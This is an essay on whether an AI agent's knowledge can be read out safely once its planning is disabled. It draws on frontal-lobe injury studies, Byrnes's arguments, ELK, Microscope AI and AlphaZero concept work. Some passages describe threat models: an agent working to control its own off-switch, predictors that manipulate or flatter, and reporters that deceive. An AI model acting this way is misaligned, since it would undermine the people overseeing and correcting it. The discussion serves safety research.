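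These operations cut the frontal cortex's connections but left most of the cortex in place, and the results varied between patients. *Localized cortical chronic traumatic encephalopathy pathology after single, severe axonal injury* describes the brains of five people who had the standard operation and died in old age. All five had severe damage to the white matter at the cut. Further forward, the white matter ranged from intact to moderately scarred.

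### Initiative and intelligence afterwards

Many patients became passive after early psychosurgery. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, a review, lists lack of will, apathy and trouble with planning among the effects. It also lists disinhibition, a loss of control over social behaviour, so the effects were not limited to passivity. Surgeons operated on more than 10,000 people in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*. One observer thought that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

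Intelligence is harder to judge, because doctors often didn't measure it. Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, found that about 30% of patients in Bristol were out of hospital a year after the operation, but reported no intelligence tests.

In the late 1930s, the psychologist Donald Hebb gave IQ tests to people whose surgeon had removed part of their frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. Four had lost the left frontal lobe. *Hebb and Cattell* reports that none of the four seemed to have a lower IQ as a result, though only one had taken a test before surgery.

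Hebb's most thorough study was of K.M., a 27-year-old man who had about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes surgically removed, from both sides. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that two months after surgery his IQ had risen from 83 to 94 on one test, and his score on another had risen from 63 to 71. He also did well at sorting things into categories and repeating numbers backwards, and he later joined the army. Practice and a change in the version of the IQ test probably helped. More importantly, the removed tissue had been damaged in an accident 11 years earlier and was causing seizures, so K.M. may have lost some abilities long before the first test. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Hebb concluded that either the removal had no effect on mental ability or the tests were too insensitive to show one.

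An early study of lobotomy, *Prefrontal Lobotomy*, used an index of impairment instead of IQ. Several patients were already impaired before the operation, and the operation didn't consistently make them better or worse. People who had lost whole sections of frontal lobe scored as highly impaired on the same index. Their scores don't fit well with Hebb's results and suggest that his tests missed something.

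In *Leukotomy revisited*, Black and colleagues (2000) compared 19 elderly patients with schizophrenia who had undergone a leukotomy between 1948 and 1972 with 11 similar patients who hadn't. The operated patients averaged 22.1 out of 30 on a general test of mental function, and the others averaged 23.6. The operated patients did significantly worse only at drawing a clock and at a go/no-go test, which requires people to respond to one signal and hold back at another. Both groups planned poorly, which Black and colleagues attributed mainly to schizophrenia.

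That study can't rule out a substantial loss, because the scores varied so widely that the 1.4-point gap is compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three. Other follow-ups were no larger. In *Long-term effects of prefrontal leucotomy*, Benson, Weir and colleagues (1981) tested 16 operated patients about 25 years after surgery and compared them with five unoperated patients and five healthy people.

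The people who best fit Barnes's description have damage to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Loring and Meador say these patients are apathetic, move little and rarely speak unless asked a question. Those who cooperate may do adequately on many tests but have trouble with go/no-go tasks. Some answer in single syllables or not at all, so nobody can find out what they know.

One anecdote from the lobotomy era supports both guesses. The Swedish doctor Gösta Rylander employed a cook who had been inventive before her lobotomy. Afterwards she could still cook her old recipes easily but made ridiculous mistakes with new ones. When she went shopping, she would get distracted by the shop windows and forget to buy food.

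### Knowing what to do and choosing badly

Better evidence comes from people who were healthy until an injury in adulthood. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described E.V.R., a 35-year-old accountant with a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Removing it damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His intellect and memory were still above average, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, and he did very well on many tests. Yet he lost his savings in a risky business venture, drifted through several jobs and divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. *Economic and social values in the brain* says he would discuss each one's seating plan and menu in detail.

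Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested E.V.R.'s social knowledge and reported in a 1991 paper that he could still think of ways to handle social situations and predict their consequences. A lack of social knowledge was therefore a poor explanation for his choices.

E.V.R. seems to have kept the ability to think of options and their consequences but lost the ability to settle on one. Damasio proposed that such patients no longer feel the bodily signals that past rewards and punishments have attached to each outcome. In the delivery robot, this would be more like damaging the value function than removing the planner. The robot could list the times for the ramp and the lift, but it would have trouble choosing between them. E.V.R.'s case gives some support to Barnes's hope that knowledge of facts can survive the loss of the mechanisms for choosing, but he was one unusually able patient, and he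 was far from passive.

Later work found some loss of knowledge after similar injuries. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting emotions from nonverbal signs. Nine patients with damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes did not differ from the healthy group. Someone who can't tell that a business partner is nervous lacks a fact about the situation and may choose badly because of it. So E.V.R.'s good answers about situations described in words don't show that such patients understand the situations they encounter in person.

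Patients' judgments about what should be done can also be a poor guide to what they will do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares two kinds of experiment with ventromedial patients. In imaginary moral dilemmas, they tended to choose the option that did the most good overall, even when it meant pushing someone in front of a trolley. When they played a game for money, they turned down unfair offers more often than other people, though accepting would have left them better off. Only the game involved real decisions, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

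### Tests of planning

The Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982, tests planning more directly. A person rearranges three coloured balls on pegs to match a target pattern in as few moves as possible. A careless first move can block a later one, so it helps to think ahead. People with damage to the outer sides of the prefrontal cortex are slower on such puzzles and need more moves, according to *The Effects of Adult Ageing and Culture on the Tower of London*. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, used a harder version with four disks. Stroke patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, while those with damage elsewhere did not, so stroke alone doesn't explain the difference.

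But a low score doesn't prove that planning itself has failed. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, treats the task as a combination of simpler operations, many of which belong to working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. A patient might think of the right sequence and lose track of it halfway. An abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports a similar result on another test, in which people divide limited time among six tasks while obeying a rule. Patients with left frontal damage scored badly because they broke the rule, not because their strategies were poor.

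In 1996, the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues named such failures "goal neglect", which means understanding a rule but failing to follow it. In Duncan's task, as *Binet's Error* describes it, pairs of letters and digits flash by on a screen. Participants have to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when a certain cue appears. They often fail to follow these instructions, even though checks confirm that they understand and remember them. According to *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, people can state the rules before and after the task and still neglect some of them during it.

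Goal neglect is good evidence that people can report a piece of knowledge that isn't guiding their behaviour, much like the robot-control models whose internal states contained an instruction that they did not follow. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the task doesn't require comparing different courses of action, and healthy older adults with lower reasoning scores also show goal neglect. Duncan explains that the mind can keep only so much of a task active at once, so some instructions drop out.

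### Frontal damage and retrieval from memory

Frontal damage impairs some kinds of remembering. In a verbal fluency test, a person has about a minute to name as many words as possible that fit a rule, such as starting with S. The words are all familiar, but the question doesn't suggest any particular one. The Canadian psychologist Brenda Milner found that patients with left frontal damage did badly on this test but normally on a test of recalling verbal material. Patients with damage to the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, showed the opposite pattern. According to *Brenda Milner*, patients with right frontal damage did normally on both tests. They struggled when given five minutes to invent as many abstract doodles as they could. They produced few designs, repeated themselves and broke the rules by drawing recognisable things such as stick figures.

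*The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* allows a comparison between this kind of retrieval and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists call fluid intelligence. It gives the gap between frontal patients and healthy people as an effect size d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The last column converts d into the average patient's position among 100 healthy people, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread:

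| Test | d | Position from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 0.46 | 32nd |
| Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word for another colour) | 0.69 | 25th |
| Verbal fluency | 1.30 | 10th |

The patients' trouble with fluency remained after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that lower fluid intelligence can't fully explain poor fluency in such patients.

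If agents resemble people in this, their answers will depend heavily on how a question is asked once planning is off. The delivery robot might correctly answer whether the north corridor closes on Wednesdays but list very little when asked for everything it knows about the building. The language models that recalled fewer facts with reasoning switched off had a similar problem. An engineer could partly compensate by asking many narrow questions, if someone knows which ones to ask.

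### How well the two guesses hold up

Barnes and Byrnes were mostly right that knowledge survives. K.M. kept his IQ, E.V.R. kept his memory and social knowledge, and Rylander's cook remembered her old recipes. The main exceptions are knowledge that patients must search for without a prompt and, after ventromedial damage, the ability to read other people's emotions.

Duncan's work offers some support for Byrnes's other guess, that patients lose the ability to solve new problems. An ordinary IQ test measures both fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. *Binet's Error* describes Duncan's view that the frontal lobes are responsible for the fluid part, which would explain why frontal damage can leave IQ unchanged. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that damage to a particular set of frontal and parietal regions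 selectively impairs reasoning about new problems. (The parietal lobes lie behind the frontal ones.)

But the loss is usually partial. About a third of healthy people would score below the average frontal patient on unfamiliar problems, and patients can solve Tower of London puzzles with extra moves. Some new problems may not require planning, or the injuries may have left part of the planner working, and the studies don't show which. They are also poorly suited to looking for Byrnes's theorem, because most of the lobotomy patients in them had severe schizophrenia and had spent decades in hospital.

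### Why an injury is not a clean removal

A brain wound or surgery destroys only part of the ability to plan, and it damages other abilities too. The frontal lobes also contribute to working memory, self-control and emotion, and the parietal lobes contribute to reasoning.

Damaged tissue can also do more harm than missing tissue. K.M. had been violent and stubborn before surgery and became pleasant afterwards, and Hebb thought the abnormal area had been disturbing the healthy brain around it. Disabling only part of a neural network's planner might cause a similar problem, because the remaining part could send misleading signals.

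Modern surgeons make smaller, more precise cuts, with better cognitive results. *Cognitive outcomes following functional neurosurgery in refractory OCD patients* reviews 13 studies of people treated for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Six found no significant change in test scores and seven found improvements, though one of those seven also found that a single score got worse. Relief from the disorder may explain some of the improvement. The results show that small frontal lesions can be harmless, but they don't show that planning is easy to remove, because the surgeons weren't trying to remove it.

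People also keep learning after an injury, so a test 25 years later may measure skills they have rebuilt. A frozen agent can't relearn anything. Engineers could copy it, disable a different part in each copy, and ask the copies and the original the same questions. They could also keep querying a network that no longer initiated any actions, whereas a doctor can learn little from a patient who has stopped answering.

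## Can discoveries be had without planning?

People would most like to ask an advanced AI system about things that nobody knows yet, such as how to cure a disease or how to make later AI systems safe. Byrnes doubted in 2022 that switching off an agent's planning could provide such answers. In Byrnes's view, an agent has to plan to find them, so its planner must run until it makes the discovery, and the agent could get out of control during that time.

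### Thoughts as moves in a game

Byrnes had set out the reasoning in an earlier post, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, about an alignment researcher who looks for mathematical guarantees on learning algorithms. The post compares making sense of a new subject with trying to win a video game. The thinker picks a thought, such as "is there an analogy between these two things?" or "does this pattern hold more generally?", as a player picks a move. Each choice affects what can come next, so the possible lines of thought multiply quickly. A problem that takes 20 steps, with 50 things to try at each step, has about 10³⁴ possible sequences. A thinker who has learned to narrow the 50 options to two good ones has only about a million to consider.

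Early hints may suggest that a line of thought is promising, but the thinker usually finds out only afterwards whether it was. Byrnes concludes that the only reliable way to succeed is to keep trying different things and learn from experience which ones work. He calls this "RL-on-thoughts", which is reinforcement learning with thoughts as the actions. A person can do it while lying still in bed, because thoughts can be rewarding or unpleasant in themselves.

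Byrnes later gave the example of a mathematician, Bob, who tries a proof strategy on one type of problem and fails. Bob is then less likely to try that strategy on similar problems. Byrnes says this change involves RL in Bob's brain, and that Bob succeeds at mathematics because such changes have happened countless times.

Bob has to keep learning in this way even after he becomes an expert, because he also has to become proficient with a concept he invented yesterday. *My AGI Threat Model*, another of Byrnes's posts, explains this in terms of the value function. In the agent it describes, even an idea like "differentiate both sides of the equation" has a value, which reflects how promising it is in a given context. The agent has to give each new idea a value and keep adjusting that value to learn when the idea helps. If that is right, developers couldn't freeze a trained agent's weights and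 then have it do research that depends on new ideas. Language models get around this to some extent, since a frozen model can see its failed attempts in its written reasoning and avoid repeating them. Byrnes doubts that this would work for a whole new field of knowledge, because models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material that is unlike anything in their weights.

An AI helping someone invent a better microscope should be able to notice that lenses might be related to symplectic transformations, a topic in mathematics, and make understanding that topic a temporary goal. It should reread a linear algebra textbook if it expects this to help, and learn which of its own thoughts tend to be productive. Byrnes argues that a system with all these abilities would, by default, also work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it reach its goal, and would then find a way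 to do so.

This leaves people with no good time to switch off the planner. There is no answer to read until the agent has found it, and by then people have already taken the risk of running the planner.

Kosoy agreed that an AI that invents concepts at a human level needs RL-on-thoughts, but thought mathematical guarantees might still be possible for such a system. The weakest part of the argument is the step from planning to seizing the off-switch. An agent can't seize an off-switch unless it knows the switch exists and can reach it. MuZero plans at a superhuman level, but its world model covers only the game. Byrnes accepts this for narrow systems, and is happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design chips. The worry is about problems like the microscope, where the agent may need to know a great deal about the world, including the people who run the agent.

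Learning from failure also doesn't have to happen inside the agent. A fixed program could draw attempts from a purely predictive model and check each one. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. A program that can check only finished solutions will need about 10²⁰ attempts on average, while one that can check every step will need about 200 tries at individual steps. But a correct step can still fail to lead to a solution, and this often becomes clear only later. The program is also searching for a result, so planning still happens, but outside the agent.

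### Keeping the world model and replacing the planner

A similar idea came up in February 2026 in the comments on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The post argues that, in practice, an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Byrnes expects an AI that searches in this way to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and thinks that only this kind of AI can go far beyond what people already know.

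Valentin Forch, a commenter, proposed a way to get the ability without the ruthless agent. In Forch's view, people differ from current AI in their perception, including their ability to form useful abstractions from raw experience, and this comes mostly from self-supervised learning. Planning methods, such as the tree search that MuZero uses, already exist and are easier to understand. Developers could therefore train a brain-like agent, discard the part that pursues goals, keep the perceptual model of the world, and query it with a classical search program. They would then have to make the model's contents intelligible, rather than give an agent the right goals.

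Byrnes agreed that the cortex, the part of the brain that learns the world model on this account, is the secret of human intelligence, but didn't think a system like it could do anything very useful without RL. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as RL. Forch listed temporal-difference learning, a standard way of updating value estimates from experience, as a classical method, while Byrnes counts it as RL. If Forch's search program is allowed to learn from its failures in this way, their positions are closer than they first appear.

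Byrnes and Forch disagreed more deeply about whether people could read the model. Byrnes described a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, such as one between node 1984357 and node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. That connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody looking at the numbers would know. Forch thought that a world model on its own should at least be easier to understand than one mixed up with a policy. Byrnes compared this to preferring a 100 km asteroid to a 150 km one when either would kill everyone.

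Forch also suggested using the world model to test whether a policy is safe. Engineers could simulate what would happen if the policy were in charge, and discard it if, say, 200 million people died. Byrnes asked how anyone would work this out from a plan made up of a few thousand numbered nodes. Forch replied that the world model doesn't directly encode the plan. That may be true, but the simulated outcome would also be unlabelled, so someone would still have to recognise the deaths in it. Decoders could help with outcomes for which people can supply labelled examples.

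Continual learning makes it harder to read an agent's stored knowledge. Byrnes estimates that a person doing something both consults and changes their world model about five times a second. Inspecting every change in an AI that worked at the same speed would slow it down enormously, while a competing firm could run 100,000 copies without inspection. Forch answered that, by this logic, the only solution is to solve alignment and be faster than everyone else. Forch preferred a political solution, in which countries agree to ban research on superintelligence and make do with human-level systems.

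Byrnes asked for an example of something momentous that Forch's kind of system could do. Forch couldn't offer one that went much beyond self-driving. A model that predicted a car and its surroundings 50 times a second, and stayed reliable over 30 seconds, would be extremely useful.

Driving suits the proposal because its possible actions and goal are known in advance, so engineers can write them into a search program. Invention is harder to set up this way. The MuZero experiments also suggest that discarding part of the agent would weaken the search, which usually did badly without a good policy and value function to guide it. Those agents had narrow world models, so search with a better model might need less guidance. Forch's proposal would let people choose the goal of the planning, which may be a real gain in safety, but it wouldn't produce discoveries without planning, because a classical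 search is still a planner.

### Knowledge that nobody has read

Byrnes's argument is about knowledge that doesn't exist yet, but a trained network can also contain knowledge that nobody has read. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to expect a slow lift whenever the building's pumps are running, and none of the engineers has noticed the connection. They could discover it by reading it out of the robot, without the robot planning anything. But the robot doesn't store a building layout that would halve delivery times, so someone or something would have to search for one.

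A useful test of whether an answer is stored in an agent is whether people can get it by running or decoding the network as it is, without also having to search. It isn't enough for the answer to follow from what the agent knows, because by that standard anyone who had learned the axioms of mathematics would already know every theorem.

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting at discoveries that a trained model contains but nobody has read out of it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), based on long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a purely predictive model instead of an RL agent, and people would use what they found inside it to decide what to do. In Olah's example, a microscope for Google Translate would give people access to all the knowledge of language the system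 had learned in order to translate, instead of giving them translations.

Such a model can learn things that people don't know without any agent planning to find them. Training involves a kind of trial and error, since it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, but it doesn't need an agent to decide what to investigate. However, the model learns only what helps it predict its data. A model trained on hospital records might learn an unknown side effect of a drug. There would be no reason to expect it to contain the design of a better drug that nobody has made, or the result of an experiment that nobody has run and that the existing data doesn't settle.

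The usual objection is that microscopes can't compete with agents. Olah largely agreed, and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for problems before release. But he still hoped that AI researchers would come to care more about understanding their systems. Hubinger added that if the leading group of developers was far ahead and had very good tools, it might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time.

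Another objection is that people may be unable to read the most valuable knowledge. Olah was more hopeful about reading networks than many others in AI safety, and imagined translating a whole network into computer code that people could follow, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Olah had found that better image models often had clearer concepts than weaker ones, and expected this to continue up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts might still be crisp but would become alien to people. That would seriously limit anyone hoping for discoveries, because they would most want to look in models with superhuman knowledge. Hubinger thought the trend might not reverse if AI systems helped people read the models.

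### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a test of whether people can learn something new from inside a trained network. Earlier work had decoded concepts from AlphaZero that chess players already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that players didn't know.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's internal state, which they found by solving

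minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints for that concept.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimizing it pushes many of those numbers to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A concept can apply to a single position, but the team was mainly interested in concepts that motivate a plan, which show up over a sequence of positions. To find these, the team used AlphaZero's tree search as well as its network.

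The team then kept only the concepts that contained information present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's own games but missing from its representation of human games. The concepts also had to be teachable, so the team checked whether another AI that lacked a concept could learn it and use it to do better on a task. Finally, the team turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

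In one position, most players would continue their kingside attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve the puzzles, studied examples of AlphaZero's play, and then tried again. They found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. This is good evidence that a trained agent can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn. However, only four players took part, and the filter had already removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

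It also doesn't show that people can get such knowledge with the planner off. Schut and colleagues regard both the network and the search as crucial, because each plays a different part in choosing a move. The directions they found are in the network, so at least part of each concept was stored there, but they used the search to find those directions.

AlphaZero had also acquired its knowledge by planning, over a huge number of games against itself. Byrnes's argument follows the same order, with the planning first and the reading afterwards. The planning was safe because AlphaZero could plan only about chess. Developers could try the same approach wherever they can write the rules of a problem into a program. Medicine is harder because nobody has a complete simulator of the human body, and an agent that experiments on real patients or in real laboratories is no longer confined to a game.

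### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, unlike medicine, a computer can check an answer without any contact with the outside world. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's language model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, for over 150 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid.

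Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a related problem in a different number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution. It is hard to find an equivalent of multiplicity for the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have about √X lifts for a sum over the first X whole numbers, or about 1,000 for the first million.

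Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both well known, so Claude had probably stored something about each from its training text. No one had yet thought of chaining the lifts in this way or found the long argument that makes it work. If someone had switched off Claude's planning in September and asked for everything it knew about prime numbers, they might have received material on both, but not the proof.

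It isn't publicly known how much reasoning the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power went into it. The best clues are its dates and length. Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading up to the proof covers 41 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the version in ordinary mathematical language runs to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the length as over 250,000 pages, but later called that claim a joke. If Claude wrote all 60,000 pages in those 41 days, it produced nearly 1,500 a day, not counting failed attempts. But the length is a poor guide to how much reasoning the proof needed, because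 Alpöge expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

The weeks of guided work fit Byrnes's account of discovery much better than the idea that Claude's weights already contained the answer. They don't prove that planning was necessary, since nobody has shown that a system without it would have failed. Alpöge chose the general direction, a job Byrnes assigns to RL-on-thoughts, so the discovery drew on a person's planning as well as Claude's reasoning.

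In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argued that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating people, and that as long as this is so, they will never work things out far beyond their human training data. The Riemann proof also makes it hard to hold both views without qualification. Either imitation can take a model further than Byrnes thought, or RL now contributes more to what models can do. Byrnes allowed for the second possibility, and expected models that rely more on RL to become ruthless by default.

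Byrnes, however, was asking for more than a single proof. In the comments, Byrnes proposed leaving millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they had produced new sciences and technologies as humanity has. Byrnes thinks current models would fail because they can imitate a person before and after learning a subject, but not the process of learning in between. The models would also need a way to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so Byrnes argues that the selection would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, this selection would outweigh what the models had learned from people.

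One commenter replied that a good enough imitation of people should include how they invent things and the social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. If that is right, an AI could plan its way to new knowledge without becoming dangerous, and the order of events would matter much less. The Riemann proof slightly supports this view, because Claude and Alpöge made a major discovery and published it without a disaster. But it is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for years and keeps changing as it learns.

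The proof has not yet given people the understanding they wanted. Landymore reports that mathematicians are struggling to follow it because Alpöge released only the computer code, with no paper explaining the ideas. They know the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can explain why, even though the reasons are all written down. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously, probably soon.

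## Is an agent safe to question once its planning is off?

Suppose an agent did no harm while learning, and its developers then disabled its planner. This removes the most direct danger, because the agent no longer chooses actions for their results. But people will act on its answers, and a wrong answer about a drug or a power grid can do unintended damage. Someone may also turn the remaining parts back into an agent.

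### Parts of the planner may survive

Researchers can completely remove a search program that is separate from the policy, although the policy may still carry the agent's goals. They can be less sure of removing planning that training has spread through a network, because parts they haven't found may do the same planning as the parts they cut out.

Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind switched off single attention layers in language models recalling facts and found that another layer often made up part of the loss. This needed no retraining, so freezing an agent's weights wouldn't prevent it. Rushing and Nanda found the same effect in several model families after removing single attention heads, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The repair was incomplete and varied a lot from one text to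 the next. Part of it came from the routine rescaling of the network's final internal state, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

Neither study removed a planner. Planning takes many coordinated steps, so it might be harder to restore than a single fact. But planning is useful so often that training may have produced several ways to do it. The Sokoban agent, for instance, could still start new plans after researchers erased its stored ones.

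How much a leftover planner matters depends on what it can influence. With Dreamer's world model, the person asking supplies the actions, so any leftover planner can influence little. A language model trained with RL is a harder case because its answers are its actions, and training has rewarded it for choosing them well. A leftover planner could still choose answers for their effect on the reader.

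### A decoder may report what people believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the screen looks normal. A model that predicts such tricks well probably represents the theft somewhere in its internal state. The owners want a decoder, called a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

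The owners train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates the model's own information about the diamond would get all of these cases right, and so would one that works out what a person watching the screen would conclude. If t(x) is the truth in situation x and h(x) is the human judgement, every training example has t(x) = h(x), so more examples of the same kind won't separate the two reporters. They disagree only when people are fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth.

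Switching off the planner doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from how people trained the decoder and would appear even if the agent had never had a goal. Turning off the planner can remove a different problem, in which an agent recognises that people are questioning it and picks answers that serve its own goals.

Das and colleagues avoided ELK in their room experiment because the simulator supplied the correct answers. For questions that nobody can check, people have to hope that a decoder trained on easier questions will still work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, tested this by training language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best decoder recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those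 it had trained on. That is encouraging, but the researchers had built in the errors and knew the right answers. A decoder for an unsolved medical question would have to generalize much further beyond its training questions.

Methods that describe internal states in words, such as activation oracles, have since let people ask a wider range of questions, but people can't tell from a fluent description which kind of reporter produced it.

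Another approach changes the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which separates facts from claims before training. *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, plans to do this. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results go into the data as facts. Everything else goes in as "this person said X", and the model estimates whether X is true. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of a 2026 interview, gives the example that if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. People could then ask the model whether X is true instead of asking what someone would say about X.

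This would help with the vault if the model learned to treat "the diamond is there" and "the guard says the diamond is there" as separate statements with separate causes. According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved ELK, because a network could hold information that it never puts into words. They also assume, without proof, that the factual way of speaking will carry over to subjects where the data contains almost only claims.

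### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only predicts can still give manipulative answers if its answers affect what it sees next. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) gives an example in which engineers ask a self-supervised system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while those about hematite are clear, so naming hematite would give the system text that is easier to predict.

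Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60% chance of being the right word and hematite 40%. The most likely pyrite article has a probability of 0.001, and the most likely hematite article has a probability of 0.01. If the system looks for the most likely combination of word and article, it compares 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 with 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. It then names hematite, the less likely word, partly because of what that answer will bring about.

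A commenter called interstice replied that this comes from searching for the most likely text. A system that samples answers according to their probabilities would still name pyrite 60% of the time, because the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles add up to 60%. Byrnes accepted this but expected practical systems to take shortcuts, such as comparing the plausibility of a few specific stories. People make this kind of error when they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

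In Byrnes's other example, a system "predicts" a plea that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless people feed it zeros. If the plea works, the inputs that follow are all zeros and easy to predict. Interstice has a stronger answer to this example. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each prediction towards what came next. The plea is a bad prediction of what comes next, so training discourages it and gives it no credit for making later inputs easier to predict. Byrnes still worried that a system could arrive at the idea by abstract reasoning. Interstice thought such manipulation possible in principle but saw no sign of it in the systems of the time.

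Freezing an agent before questioning it stops its answers from affecting its training. However, an RL agent has already been trained in an environment where its outputs determined its next inputs. If developers also rewarded it for answers that people liked, it may have learned to flatter, and it could keep doing so with planning off. An agent whose answers were shaped by RL is in this respect a worse source than a world model that learned only to predict.

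Even an honest forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose that a published 5% chance of a bank run leaves customers calm, so the true chance stays at 5%, but a published 90% chance leads them to withdraw their money, which raises the true chance to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the less harmful forecast, though somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

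A predictor may also reproduce the goals of the agents it predicts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says this risk seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Asking "What would the company's chief negotiator say?" could therefore produce an answer that serves the negotiator.

Byrnes described a subtler case in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). People might ask a predictor for the most likely story in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease within ten years. In that story, scientists may get the cure from an AI much like the predictor. If the predictor's output depicts such an AI as manipulative, the story will contain manipulative advice. Byrnes thought this very unlikely and suggested asking for a story in which the inventors have no access to an AI. The remedy is easy to apply, but it works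 only when people can identify every agent whose advice the answer might reproduce.

### The world model may be wrong, or an attacker may mislead it

An answer can be dangerously wrong even when no motive shaped it. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested language-based world models that predict what a computer will do when someone runs a command. Developers want to use such models to check an AI agent's commands before it runs them. The models failed up to 95% of the time in some categories of test. The tests were designed to expose weaknesses, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

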